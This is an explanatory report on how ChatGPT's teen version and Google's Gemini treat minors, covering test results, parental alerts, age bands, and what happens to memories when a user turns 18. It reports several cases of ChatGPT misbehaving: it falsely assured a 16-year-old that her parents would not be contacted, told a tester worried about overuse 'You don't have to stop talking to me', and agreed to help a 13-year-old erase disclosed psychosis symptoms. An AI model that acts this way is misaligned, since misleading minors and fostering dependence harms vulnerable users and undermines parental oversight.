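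Parents who link their account to their teenager's get further controls. They can set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and OpenAI may alert them if its systems detect signs of suicide, self-harm or violence. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders in August and started sending them on September 10. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) notes that the alerts share little information and that parents still cannot read the conversations. This is a reasonable compromise for a girl like Hannah, whose parents would learn that she had talked about disordered eating but not what she had written.

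None of this is available to parents who never link an account. Torney and Radesky say parental controls on social media have not helped most families, because people don't understand them or don't use them.

The teen version changes what ChatGPT says to Hannah much more than what OpenAI keeps about her. Memory was on by default in the institute's test accounts, and OpenAI trains on teenagers' chats by default, as it does with other users' chats. OpenAI doesn't currently show teenagers ads. Eligible teenagers in the United States can connect Apple Health data and medical records to ChatGPT. This health feature is on by default, but the teenager must give permission before any records are imported, and a parent with a linked account can turn the feature off. Hannah could still reach 18 with medical records as well as old chats in her account.

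### What the testers found

The institute had already spent weeks testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts when OpenAI announced the new version. It ran one round of prompts between July 13 and August 17 and repeated many of them between August 25 and September 28, for a total of more than 4,000. The accounts belonged to invented users aged 13 to 17, except those registered to 19-year-olds to test age prediction.

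The comparison is a good one, but the institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so a difference in the answers might not come from the teen version. The institute also did not calculate how often its scorers agreed, and it ran its tests only from the San Francisco Bay Area.

ChatGPT followed many of the limits. It refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, before and after the launch, and generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. In one series of prompts about eating disorders, it refused to give a 13-year-old a minimum calorie number, refused to help her hide her behavior from her mother, and recognized several physical danger signs. Hannah would have needed answers like these at 14. ChatGPT was less consistent with violent role-play, sometimes declining a scene and then playing it anyway.

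The results for teenagers in crisis were mixed. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a particular kind of professional or general medical help. Testers sent these prompts from accounts of 13-year-olds in both rounds.

| Share of responses to the 201 prompts that... | Before launch | After launch |
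|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged involving a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six responses and could be due to chance, since a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next. About 20 fewer responses named a hotline, which is harder to attribute to chance. That change varied by topic. For depression, the share naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, while for substance use it rose from 4% to 58%. No response about eating disorders named one in either round, though a slightly larger share offered some kind of resource after the launch.

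The answers also became harder to read. They were about half as long as before, which probably helps, but their average reading level on the matched prompts rose from eighth grade to nearly tenth. Across all the mental-health prompts in the second round, the average was eleventh grade. A 13-year-old is usually in seventh or eighth grade.

OpenAI's promise to make ChatGPT less like a friend had little visible effect. The institute sent ChatGPT 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up from the accounts of a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most answers hardly changed after the launch. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It reliably suggested talking to an adult when the problem was a stranger or an aggressive brother, but rarely when the problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

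Homework reminders appeared in 91% of test runs with Study Mode off, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments, up from about 80% before the launch. OpenAI says in *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) that, after consulting education experts and teenagers, it deliberately chose to let teenagers leave Study Mode during Study Hours. Parents, however, may expect Study Hours to keep teenagers in Study Mode. Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts.

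Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that the new version doesn't act very differently from the old one and that parents would have no way to tell. That fits the results on friendship and homework, but it fits the crisis results less well, because several of those changed, some for the better and some for the worse.

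### Alerts, and a request to forget

The institute's most worrying result was that no alert reached the parents' accounts when testers posing as teenagers wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each one to a parent's, and held conversations of up to an hour.

Testers received four alerts, all from accounts they had used for weeks. Before the launch, they used one account to send 541 messages that warranted a crisis resource, and received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first such message. After the launch, they used another account to send 251 such messages and received two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the subject.

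The institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. If so, a girl who has used ChatGPT for homework for two years and then discloses an eating disorder might not trigger an alert. But a system with no memory could produce the same pattern, because an account that sends hundreds of crisis messages gives it hundreds of chances to detect one. The accounts that produced alerts were also on paid plans, while the new accounts were on the free plan. The test can't separate these explanations, but under any of them, alerts are unreliable for a first disclosure.

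OpenAI disputes the result. It told ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active. Alerts can't work until about three hours after accounts are linked, and OpenAI added this to its help page only after reviewing the institute's draft. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. So the delay explains some of the missing alerts but not all, and the institute doesn't say how many accounts were in each group. The delay is also a problem for families that link accounts because a child is already in trouble.

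In one conversation, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old with a linked account that it would not contact her parents, even though alerts to them were on. The model cannot message a parent, but OpenAI's system can, so the assurance misled her and broke the commitment to make clear what teenagers can expect.

A tester posing as a 13-year-old described symptoms of psychosis, then took it back and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, but still recommended talking to an adult. The institute says this broke the rule against helping a minor hide symptoms, and wants OpenAI to treat a request to forget symptoms as a warning sign.

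The institute is right that the request was a warning sign, but that doesn't mean ChatGPT should have refused to delete anything. If a teenager learns that she can never take back a disclosure, she may not make another. OpenAI could remove the item from the memory that tailors her answers, which would preserve her control over later conversations, and still let its safety system consider what she had just written.

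### OpenAI's other replies and its own tests

OpenAI also told Fried that age prediction can take up to two weeks, twice as long as the institute's test. It says users get some added protections in the meantime, though these are weaker than the ones in the teen version. The testers didn't notice any added protections.

OpenAI says its larger-scale data show an increase in hotline information displayed to under-18 users over the period. OpenAI and the institute could both be right, because the number of displays can rise when more teenagers use ChatGPT or when more of them are in distress as school starts. The institute measured how often a hotline appeared when psychiatrists thought it should, on prompts its own staff selected. Neither figure gives the share of real teenagers in crisis who got a hotline. OpenAI, unlike the institute, has the conversations needed to estimate that share.

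Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates, ABC News reports. Any influence from that funding would presumably have favored OpenAI, but the institute still gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk," for everyone under 18.

OpenAI has begun to publish its own under-18 evaluations in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to the launch announcement, these use difficult cases involving self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content to measure how well the model's answers meet the standards for teenagers. They can show whether a new model does better than the last one on the same cases, but because they test only the model's answers, they would not catch a missing alert or a 15-year-old in the adult version. The institute credits OpenAI for these evaluations but says the company has published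 no safety data on individual features.

### One band, several bands or gradual change

ChatGPT's rules change once, at 18. The institute detected no differences between accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, including in vocabulary, complexity and subject matter. The rules stay the same long enough for Hannah to fall ill and recover.

The United Kingdom's Children's Code, which the data protection regulator issued in 2020, divides childhood more finely, into five age bands: 0 to 5, 6 to 9, 10 to 12, 13 to 15 and 16 to 17. The regulator offers the bands as a guide to what children can usually understand at each stage and does not require five versions of a product. The code covers how services handle personal data, including privacy settings and how a service explains them, but not what a chatbot may discuss. A service that can't tell how old its users are may apply the code's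 standards to everyone.

Only the top two age bands would matter for ChatGPT, which officially doesn't allow users under 13. A company that had served Hannah since she began using the smart speaker would change its rules when she turned 10, 13, 16 and 18.

An assistant with persistent memory could take a more personal approach, gradually loosening its rules as a teenager shows signs of maturity in her conversations. A parent does something similar when extending the curfew of a daughter who keeps coming home on time.

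| | One band, 13 to 17 | Finer bands | Gradual change based on history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | High: one date matters | High: a few dates matter | Low |
| Fit to the person | Poor at both ends | Better for a typical teenager | Best, if the signs are valid |
| Errors | Fewer, but with larger effects | More, but with smaller effects | Hard to detect or appeal |
| Incentive to seem older | Strong, for the full adult version | Weaker near 18, new at 16 | Present in every conversation |
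| Monitoring needed | Over or under 18 | A birth date | Years of conversations |

Applying one set of rules to all teenagers is crude, but there are reasonable arguments for it. The worst harms don't decline steadily with age. Adam Raine was 16 when he died, and a 17-year-old in crisis needs a hotline as much as a 13-year-old does. One set of rules is also easier to test. The institute needed about 2,000 prompts to examine one version of ChatGPT, and testing a second set of rules as thoroughly might take as many again. OpenAI also doesn't yet follow its current rules consistently, which is a fair reason to fix that before writing more.

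A single set of rules for users aged 13 to 17 that is cautious enough for a 13-year-old will be too strict for many 17-year-olds, who can escape it by claiming to be adults and so lose protections they still need. The American Psychological Association, which commented on a draft of the Under-18 Principles, encourages developers to be more protective of younger users. That advice is hard to follow with a single set of rules, because a 13-year-old gets the same protections as a 17-year-old.

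Splitting the band at 16 would improve the fit if the company knows the user's birth date. Software that guesses ages isn't accurate enough to do this. Suppose its errors follow the bell curve used earlier for facial estimates, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. A girl who has just turned 17 is in the middle of the band from 16 to 17, so the software places her there only if its estimate is within a year of her true age, which happens 31% of the time. It would correctly place her under 18 about 66% of the time. For someone aged 14 and a half, in the middle of the band from 13 to 15, the figures are 45% and 92%.

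These extra errors would matter less than mistaking a child for an adult. A 15-year-old who passed for 16 would get rules written for someone slightly older but keep her other protections. A 14-year-old tempted to lie about her age could tell a less dangerous lie, because claiming to be 16 might get her most of what she wanted without moving her into the adult version. A 17-year-old would also gain less by pretending to be 18.

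Gradual change comes closest to the idea of evolving capacities, and it has a legal precedent. In the Gillick case of 1985, the House of Lords held that a doctor may treat a child under 16 without a parent's consent if the child understands enough to decide for herself.

A doctor, though, makes that judgment about one treatment, can question the child in person, and is accountable for the decision. An assistant would have to infer maturity from chats about everything, and there is no agreed measure to check its inference against. If it took fluent writing as a sign of maturity, it would put teenagers who write in a second language or have a learning disability at a disadvantage. A user also couldn't correct a wrong judgment of her maturity the way she can correct a wrong age, because no document proves maturity.

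The incentives are a worse problem. If calm and stable conversations earned teenagers more freedom, they would have a reason to hide what the teen protections exist to catch, as Hannah would have had with her eating disorder at 14. Teenagers who deleted their old chats would also lose the evidence of their maturity. The company would have to analyze years of a child's private conversations, which New York's new law may partly forbid.

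Making every rule depend on an account's history would also make the whole product less predictable. If the institute is right that alerts already depend on history, a parent can't know whether one would arrive, and a tester with a new account can't find out what happens on an old one.

The assistant could avoid some of these faults by using what it remembers only to add caution, never to remove a protection. If it remembered that a user had an eating disorder, for example, it would be more careful about diets whatever the user's age. Nobody would gain freedom by acting older. Teenagers might still hide an illness to avoid the extra caution, and an outdated memory could keep that caution in place long after they recovered.

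On balance, two age bands based on birth date, 13 to 15 and 16 to 17, look like the best rule a company could apply now. The protections against suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content would stay the same from 13 to 17. Two things would change at 16: how far ChatGPT respects a teenager's wish to keep an ordinary health matter from her parents, and how much control she has over her settings. A minor whose age the company has only guessed would get the rules for 13 to 15 until she gave her real birth date. The institute also recommends simpler wording for younger users, with the reading level matched to the age on the account, which OpenAI already has.

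OpenAI could also narrow the gap between the teen and adult versions by applying some of the teen rules to adults. Elgan argues that by launching a safer version for teenagers, OpenAI has admitted that it knows how to make ChatGPT less harmful and chooses not to do so for adults. As a general charge this goes too far, because some of the limits would take away things that adults may reasonably want, such as a violent scene in a story. The argument is much stronger for the rule on implied feelings, which would take little away from most adults. If OpenAI applied that rule to everyone, it would at least cover a 15-year-old whom the age prediction had missed.

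## What happens when a ChatGPT user turns 18

When a ChatGPT user turns 18, OpenAI replaces the teen rules with the adult ones and ends parents' control of the account. The user's chats stay in the account, and ChatGPT's memories of the user apparently do too. OpenAI's help page *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes the change of rules in some detail but doesn't mention memory.

### The week before and the day itself

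An account leaves the teen version when a verified birth date shows that the user has turned 18, or when OpenAI otherwise determines that the user is an adult. Hannah typed her real birth date at 13 and nobody checked it, so OpenAI would have to determine in some other way that she is an adult. OpenAI doesn't explain how much weight it gives to a typed date.

OpenAI notifies the user about a week before the change and sends a reminder on the day or shortly before. It also notifies a parent with a linked account. The teen protections stay on until that date. OpenAI then turns them off and gives the user the adult features and full control of her settings. The parental link ends at the same time, so her parents can no longer set Quiet Hours or receive safety alerts.

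In the adult version, she may also start to see ads if she is on the free plan or the cheap Go plan. OpenAI doesn't currently show ads to teenagers. If she pays for a Pro plan, she may be able to use a "dot," an agent that keeps working between conversations and is available only to people aged 18 and older, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

After turning 18, a user can restore some of ChatGPT's teen protections. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a setting that makes ChatGPT more careful about graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual or violent role-play, and content promoting unhealthy dieting. The setting is on for teenagers, and OpenAI switches it off automatically when they become adults. Switching it back on doesn't restore all the teen protections, and OpenAI describes no way for an adult to keep the whole teen version.

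She can also accept a new invitation from a parent, or name a Trusted Contact. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a Trusted Contact is one person whom OpenAI may notify about a serious concern involving suicide. The feature doesn't cover eating disorders, so if Hannah were still ill at 18, it wouldn't replace the alerts about disordered eating that her parents could receive until her birthday. OpenAI doesn't specify whether linking the accounts again would restore those alerts.

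As of late November 2026, OpenAI was still rolling out the automatic move to "eligible accounts." It doesn't report how many accounts it has moved. If the roughly 100 million teenagers who, Engadget reports, use ChatGPT each week were spread evenly over ages 13 to 19, about 14 million would turn 18 every year, or nearly 40,000 a day. An 18-year-old still in the teen version can try to leave it by verifying her age, though OpenAI doesn't offer verification on every account.

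### When the move comes too early

A teenager who added three years to her age at sign-up will be 15 when the age listed on her account reaches 18. If her parents have linked their account to hers, they will get a notice that she is about to lose her teen protections. This may be their first sign that the birth date is false.

Parents can't correct the age category themselves, however. Only the teenager can verify her age, so OpenAI tells parents to ask her to open her settings, check her age category and select "Verify age" if the option is there. The settings page doesn't show that option for accounts OpenAI has already classified as 18 or older, so it may be missing for teenagers misclassified as adults. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the option disappears when the notice goes out or only after the move.

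The route back used to be easier to find. The late-summer version of OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* described an "I'm under 18" option that users could reach from the message announcing their new features. It also gave the address of the verification page. The November version mentions neither. The verification page still exists, and OpenAI suggests opening it in a web browser to check whether an account is eligible.

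A teenager who gets that far goes through Persona's check, but a selfie is poor evidence that someone is 16 and not 18. If the check shows that she is a minor, OpenAI "may keep or restore" her protections, and her parents may have to link their account again. This process depends on a teenager wanting to give up features she has just gained. A girl who lied about her age to get the adult version won't do it unless her parents insist. A better design would let a linked parent dispute the date and would keep the teen protections on until the dispute was settled. Parents could abuse this to keep the protections on a real 18-year-old's account, but she could end the dispute by showing a document that proves her age.

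### What happens to the memories

OpenAI appears to have made no explicit statement about what happens to a user's memories at 18. It doesn't mention memory in its help page on the transition, or turning 18 in its help page on memory. The closest it comes is to say, with small variations on several pages, that other account settings will not change.

Taken literally, the promise to leave settings alone covers whether memory is on or off, but not a stored note such as "has an eating disorder". The on/off setting should therefore carry over when the user turns 18. For linked teenagers, OpenAI turns on the use of saved memories by default where the feature is available, though it may be off in some regions. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that a parent can turn it off. It would then presumably stay off after the birthday until the new adult changed it.

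According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, chats on a personal account stay until the user deletes them, with no exception for chats from before the user turned 18. Saved memories also last until someone removes them. OpenAI describes no review, reset or expiry at 18 for either, so a user who turns 18 very probably keeps all of them. A tester could easily check this by saving a few memories a month before the account holder turns 18 and looking for them after the birthday.

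OpenAI also doesn't say whether the notice sent a week ahead reminds the user that memory is on, or whether the system records how old she was when she disclosed something. The system would need that record to treat a 14-year-old's confidences differently from an adult's. The setting that lets OpenAI train its models on her conversations presumably carries over like the others, so a new adult who never checks it would keep contributing her chats under a setting that she or her parents chose, or left unchanged, years earlier.

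### What each control deletes

Once she turns 18, Hannah alone decides what ChatGPT remembers. Several of the controls sound as if they delete information but only change what ChatGPT uses. OpenAI describes most of the controls on its memory page and the rules for chats and files on its retention page.

| If she... | This happens | This stays |
|---|---|---|
| turns memory off | ChatGPT stops using memory to tailor answers | Her past chats |
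| turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI deletes what it remembered from past chats within 30 days | The chats and any saved memories |
| selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the subject less | The stored information and its source |
| deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that memory | The chat it came from, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| deletes a chat | It vanishes from her account, and OpenAI schedules permanent deletion within 30 days | A saved memory made from it, and files saved separately |
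| selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information shown in the summary goes, and memory turns off | Her past chats |
| archives or locks a chat | It leaves her regular chat list | The chat, and anything ChatGPT already remembered from it |

The 30-day deletion of chats has exceptions. OpenAI may keep a chat longer for security or legal reasons, and the deletion doesn't cover chats that OpenAI has already stripped of identifying details and separated from her account.

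OpenAI also reserves the right to use context for limited safety purposes when memory is off. This probably includes the "safety summaries" introduced in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. For example, someone might write on Monday about wanting to die, then ask on Wednesday how much of a common medicine is dangerous. Wednesday's question looks ordinary by itself, but the note lets ChatGPT connect it with Monday's message.

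OpenAI keeps these notes for "a limited time" but doesn't say how long. It also doesn't say whether users can see them, whether deleting a chat deletes the note made from it, or whether notes about a 17-year-old are deleted when she turns 18. In May the work covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Hannah's disclosure at 14 might never have led to a note, and any note would probably be gone four years later.

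### Hannah's birthday

Suppose Hannah is training for a half-marathon when she turns 18, two years after recovering from an eating disorder. Until her birthday, the teen rules required ChatGPT to answer any request for a strict diet cautiously. Those rules no longer apply, but ChatGPT may still have the original conversation about her disorder. Unless the system has revised them, it may also have the saved memory "has an eating disorder" and a line about it in her memory summary. So if she asks for a training diet, an ordinary question from an adult, ChatGPT may still warn her about restricting food because of something she said in ninth grade.

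She may want the disclosure gone. OpenAI names the places where remembered information can sit but doesn't prescribe an order for clearing them. This one seems safest:

1. Delete the disclosure from her saved memories and from the memory summary.
2. Turn memory off, so that ChatGPT doesn't write the same note again from an old chat while she works.
3. Delete every chat in which she mentioned the illness, including archived and locked ones.
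4. Delete related files, such as a food diary, from Library or Space (the places where ChatGPT stores files) and from any projects.
5. Check her standing instructions, and disconnect apps that hold the same information, such as Gmail or her medical records.
6. Wait about a month for the deletions to go through, then turn memory back on if she wants it and ask ChatGPT what it remembers about her.

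Finding the chats is the hard part. If she started five a week from 13 to 18, she has about 1,300 of them, and a search for "eating disorder" won't find the one in which she wrote that she had skipped lunch again. The memory summary isn't a complete list either. ChatGPT sometimes shows the sources it drew on under an answer, so she could ask about diets and check which sources appear. But OpenAI warns that these may not include everything that shaped the response, so she can't be certain she has found every chat. Her legal rights beyond these steps depend on where she lives.

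Deleting everything would be more thorough, but she would lose five years of history. She could also leave the old account alone and open another. Since late October, OpenAI has let people stay signed in to two accounts on a phone, each with its own chats and memory. The assistant in the new account would know nothing about her, but the disclosure would remain in the old one, and she would have to remember which account she was using.

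Correcting the memory may suit her better than deleting it. She can tell ChatGPT the information is out of date, or edit the summary to read "recovered from an eating disorder at 16." The corrected note is true, and it still gives ChatGPT a reason to be careful if she relapses, while making it less likely to treat every question about food as a symptom. But nothing prompts her to make the change, and at 18 she may have forgotten the note exists.

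### Keeping the history or starting fresh

Most of what ChatGPT remembers about an 18-year-old is harmless, and some of it is useful, such as the college essay she is drafting or the kind of explanation that helps her with chemistry. Deleting all memories when users turn 18 would annoy many users in order to protect them from a few harmful memories.

Safety is the more serious argument for continuity, and OpenAI has some evidence for it. OpenAI reports that its May changes, which included safety summaries, raised the rate of safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others, in tests that spread warning signs over several conversations. These were internal tests on deliberately difficult cases, and the company didn't publish the starting rates, so a 39% gain could mean a rise from 20% of answers to 28%, or from 60% to 83%. The effect is still plausible,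 because a model without access to earlier conversations can't take their warning signs into account.

But this evidence supports keeping short-lived notes about danger, separate from ordinary memory, not keeping a four-year-old disclosure to personalize everyday answers. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so even summaries written for this narrow purpose contain some mistakes. An error in general memory could last much longer because general memory has no time limit.

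On the other hand, Hannah was a child when she made the disclosure. At 14, she was looking for help that evening and can hardly have been deciding what an assistant should know about her as an adult. The adult rules are supposed to give her own wishes more weight, which is difficult if an old note keeps influencing the answers without her noticing.

An automatic wipe poses a less obvious danger to someone who is still ill at 18. The teen rules would stop applying to her on the same day that ChatGPT lost its memory of her illness. If she then asked for a very low-calorie meal plan, ChatGPT would respond to her as it would to any adult with no known history of illness.

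A review at 18 would handle both cases better than either extreme. OpenAI already sends a notice a week ahead and has a page where users can correct their memory summary, so the notice could link to that page. Choosing a default for people who ignore the link, probably most of them, is harder. Ordinary facts could carry over. Sensitive disclosures more than a year or two old could stay out of tailored answers until the user decided what to do with them. Recent ones could stay in use because they are more likely to be true and to matter for the user's safety.

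This has drawbacks. Software would have to pick out the sensitive items and would sometimes make mistakes. Because the summary is incomplete, the review would miss things. A message reminding a girl of her eating disorder a week before her birthday could upset her, or a brother could read it over her shoulder, so the notice itself should not name any subjects. These design problems look manageable, and less serious than leaving her to discover the note by accident.

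### All at once or in stages

OpenAI's current method has the advantage of being clear. Parents know when their control ends, and the new adult gets what she is legally entitled to without having to prove she is ready. It would be hard to justify letting a parent manage a 19-year-old's settings without her consent.

But a user's need for protection doesn't end when she turns 18. When OpenAI launched the teen version, it wrote that teenagers' access should come with protections that "reflect their developmental stage." A girl is at the same stage the day after her 18th birthday as the day before, and often still at the same school and living in the same home. Yet she loses the content limits, her parents' alerts and any Quiet Hours they had set.

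Splitting the teen rules at 16 would let teenagers learn to manage their own settings, including memory, while they still had protections against the worst harms. If Hannah's parents had been managing her memory setting until then, she could have taken it over at 16, when she recovered, and corrected what the assistant remembered about her.

Some of the change could also come later without overriding anyone. OpenAI could leave "Reduce sensitive content" on when a user turns 18 and let her switch it off at any time, including on her birthday. She would have the same choices as now, with a different default. Because people tend to leave defaults alone, some adults would find that ChatGPT refused to write a violent scene in a story and not know why, though the notice could explain it. But a 15-year-old whom OpenAI had mistakenly moved to the adult settings would keep the content limits unless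 she found the setting and turned it off.

The alerts need a different arrangement, since an adult has to choose for herself who receives them. OpenAI could invite her to name a Trusted Contact in the same notice about the end of the parental link, so that there needn't be a gap. It could also extend the feature to eating disorders, which it already tries to detect in teenagers. Many 18-year-olds would decline, as they are entitled to. Others might choose a friend or an older sister, whom they would have told the truth at 14 more readily than a parent.

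## Google's approach: parental supervision from childhood, memory only for adults

ChatGPT accepts users at 13, remembers them by default and very probably keeps those memories when they become adults. Google lets younger children use Gemini if a parent agrees, but limits its memory features to users aged 18 and over.

### Before 13

A child under 13, or under the equivalent age in her country, can use Gemini only through a supervised account, which a parent manages with the Family Link app. Google keeps Gemini off until the parent turns it on, and emails the parent when the child first uses it. It doesn't offer Gemini to supervised accounts in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Oberoi (2026), in *Google could soon let you put your kids' Gemini chats on a timer*, says parents can only allow Gemini or block it, although Google appears to be working on daily time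 limits.

Google's extra filters for minors are meant to stop Gemini from claiming to be a person, claiming to have emotions or playing harmful characters. Google also asks parents to teach children that Gemini is not a friend and that they shouldn't discuss personal problems or secrets with it. At 9, Hannah is lonely at school and is the kind of child who would forget that advice.

If she did, Gemini would not remember what she said for long. A setting called Keep Activity stores a user's chats in her account, and children under 13 can't turn it on. When the setting is off, Google holds chats for 72 hours and Gemini uses only the last 24 hours of a chat as context, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). But if a child reports a bad answer, as Google encourages her to do, Google may keep the report and the surrounding conversation for up to three years, disconnected from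 her account. Google's *Family Link Disclosure for Parents of Children under 13* also lists technical data, such as the device and the time of a request, that Google collects when a child uses its services.

Common Sense Media's *Gemini Under 13* credits Google with making clear that Gemini is a computer, but finds many of its answers unsuitable for children. The average answer was written at a tenth- to eleventh-grade reading level. Gemini gave child accounts specific instructions for getting illegal drugs. A 5-year-old and a 12-year-old got the same answers, and a child who asked for simpler language had to ask again in the next chat. Common Sense Media attributes some of these problems to Gemini's lack of memory. That seems only partly right, because Google knows the child's age from her account and could pass it to the model with every question, without storing anything she has said.

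### From 13 to 17

It takes several of Google's pages to work out what Gemini keeps about a 15-year-old.

| Age | Who controls access | Chat storage (Keep Activity) | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | A parent | Unavailable | None |
| 13 to 17 | The teenager, or a parent who still supervises the account | Off unless someone turns it on | Apparently none |
| 18 and over | The user | On by default | Available, depending on country and plan |

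Google turns Keep Activity on by default for users aged 18 or over. It is unavailable only to children under 13, so teenagers can presumably turn it on themselves. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2025) stated that users under 18 "can choose to turn it on."

Teenagers have good reasons to turn on Keep Activity. According to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*, a personal account without it has no list of recent chats, so a student can't go back to an earlier chemistry explanation. She also can't connect Gemini to Google Docs or YouTube. Once she turns the setting on, Google saves her chats for 18 months unless she picks another period. Under its general terms, Google also uses them to train its models, and human reviewers read some of them. Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, disconnected from her account, even if she deletes the originals. A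 teenager who only wants to find her old homework help has to accept these terms too.

Google sets stricter age limits on Gemini's memory of chats than on storing them. Users under 18 can't use saved information, such as "always give me vegetarian recipes," according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Google's *Personal Intelligence*, which tailors answers using past chats and apps such as Gmail, is also for adults only. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that the new memory summary, which users can read and edit, has the same restriction.

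Google's current rules for teenagers are not entirely clear. The page on saved information uses an older menu name, so its rules may have changed, and the current privacy notice makes the use of past chats depend on "eligibility" without giving an age. Google also doesn't enforce all its published limits. The memory summary is officially only for paying users in the United States, but Keverenge found it working on a free account in another country. Keverenge doesn't report testing the age limit.

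These limits also depend on Google having the right age. Supervised accounts help, because a parent who sets one up for a 9-year-old has little reason to enter a false birth date, and Google then has the date years before it matters. A 14-year-old who claims to be 19 when she opens her own account would get the adult defaults unless Google detected that she was a minor. Google's *New digital protections for kids, teens and parents* calls understanding a user's age "one of the most complex challenges."

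### What Gemini can use at 18

Gemini's Memory feature draws "personalised insights", which may include sensitive information, from the chats in a user's stored activity. Google's retention rules make no exception for chats from before the user turned 18, so Memory can probably use any chats still in Hannah's account when the feature becomes available to her. She might not have to turn it on, since the setting was on by default when Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announced it to British users.

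How much chat history remains depends on what she chose as a teenager. If she never turned on Keep Activity, at most three days of chats remain. Google doesn't make clear whether it switches the setting on when a user turns 18, but doing so wouldn't recover deleted chats.

If she turned Keep Activity on at 13 and didn't change the 18-month limit, the oldest chat still saved on her eighteenth birthday would date from when she was 16 and a half. What she wrote at 14 about her eating disorder would already have been deleted, even if she had chosen the longest fixed period, 36 months. It would remain only if she had turned automatic deletion off.

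Hannah does much better under these rules than on ChatGPT because of a time limit that isn't specific to children. The limit wouldn't help a girl who fell ill at 17. Her chats would still be in the account at 18, and Memory could start using them without her choosing to allow it. She could delete them first, which Google says stops Gemini from using them to personalize answers. If she has the memory summary, she could also correct it and view its history of changes. But she would have to know that the old chats matter. The simplest fix would be for Memory to use only chats written after the user's 18th birthday, unless the user chose to include older ones.

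### The January 2026 dispute over supervision

Until this year, children could on their own end parental supervision of their Google accounts at 13. Google said it emailed the child and the parent shortly before the birthday. If the child then chose to manage the account alone, the parent could no longer block apps or set downtime, and location sharing was turned off.

On January 12, Melissa McKay, president of the American online safety group Digital Childhood Institute, posted on LinkedIn about the email her youngest child had received (Munim, 2026, *Google accused of emailing teenager, telling him how to remove parental controls*). The email promised "access to more Google apps and services" at 13, according to The Independent's *Google accused of 'grooming' 13-year-old by telling them to ditch parental controls*. McKay wrote that Google was treating parents as "a temporary inconvenience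 to be outgrown" and called the practice "grooming for engagement."

The post spread quickly. Kate Charlet, Google's global head of privacy, safety and security, replied that Google emailed parents too, so that families could decide together. She also announced that any supervised minor would soon need a parent's approval to end supervision. *Google Backtracks on Teen Parental Controls After Public Backlash* (Constantinescu, 2026) describes how Google dropped the old policy within days after following it for years.

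Google still emails both parent and child when the child turns 13. The child can update her account and keep supervision, or ignore the email and leave everything as it was. She needs a parent's approval to end supervision before 18, but the parent can end it at any time after she turns 13.

Google hasn't finished updating its help pages to match the new rule. On a page for supervised teenagers, it still explains how to stop supervision without a parent's help, though doing so locks the teenager's devices for 24 hours. On a page for parents, it gives the new rule but also lists "Block your child from stopping supervision" among the things a parent can't do.

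### Should a parent have a veto until 18?

"Grooming" is too strong a word for an email that also went to parents, but the complaint behind it was reasonable. The age of 13 comes from a privacy law, not from a judgment that children that age no longer need supervision. Google also gains when teenagers use more of its services, so it is a poor adviser on when they are ready to manage without supervision. The new rule lets parents decide whether their 13-year-old is mature enough for supervision to end. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, told The Independent that every child develops differently and that parents should decide "with their child" when the controls change.

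But parents who have a veto don't have to decide anything with their child. A 17-year-old who drives to work still needs permission to leave supervision, and a controlling parent can refuse for no reason. That is hard to reconcile with the idea of evolving capacities.

A supervised teenager's privacy depends on how her account began. If a parent added supervision to an account she already had, the parent can't use Family Link to read her messages or check her past searches. But if the parent created the account when she was under 13, Google lets the parent reset the password, sign in as the child and export its data. The supervision settings stay the same until the child updates the account, so if she ignored one email at 13, her parent may still be able to do this when she is 15. If she has also turned on Keep Activity, her parent could read her Gemini chats.

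Google should bring back the old procedure, with its notice to the parent and 24-hour lock, for older teenagers. It could keep the parent's veto until 16 and then let a teenager end supervision after a day's notice, which would give the family time to talk. Some 16-year-olds would end supervision too early, but they would still have Gemini's teenage filters, which depend on the age in the account and not on supervision.

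### What a teenager gains and loses without memory

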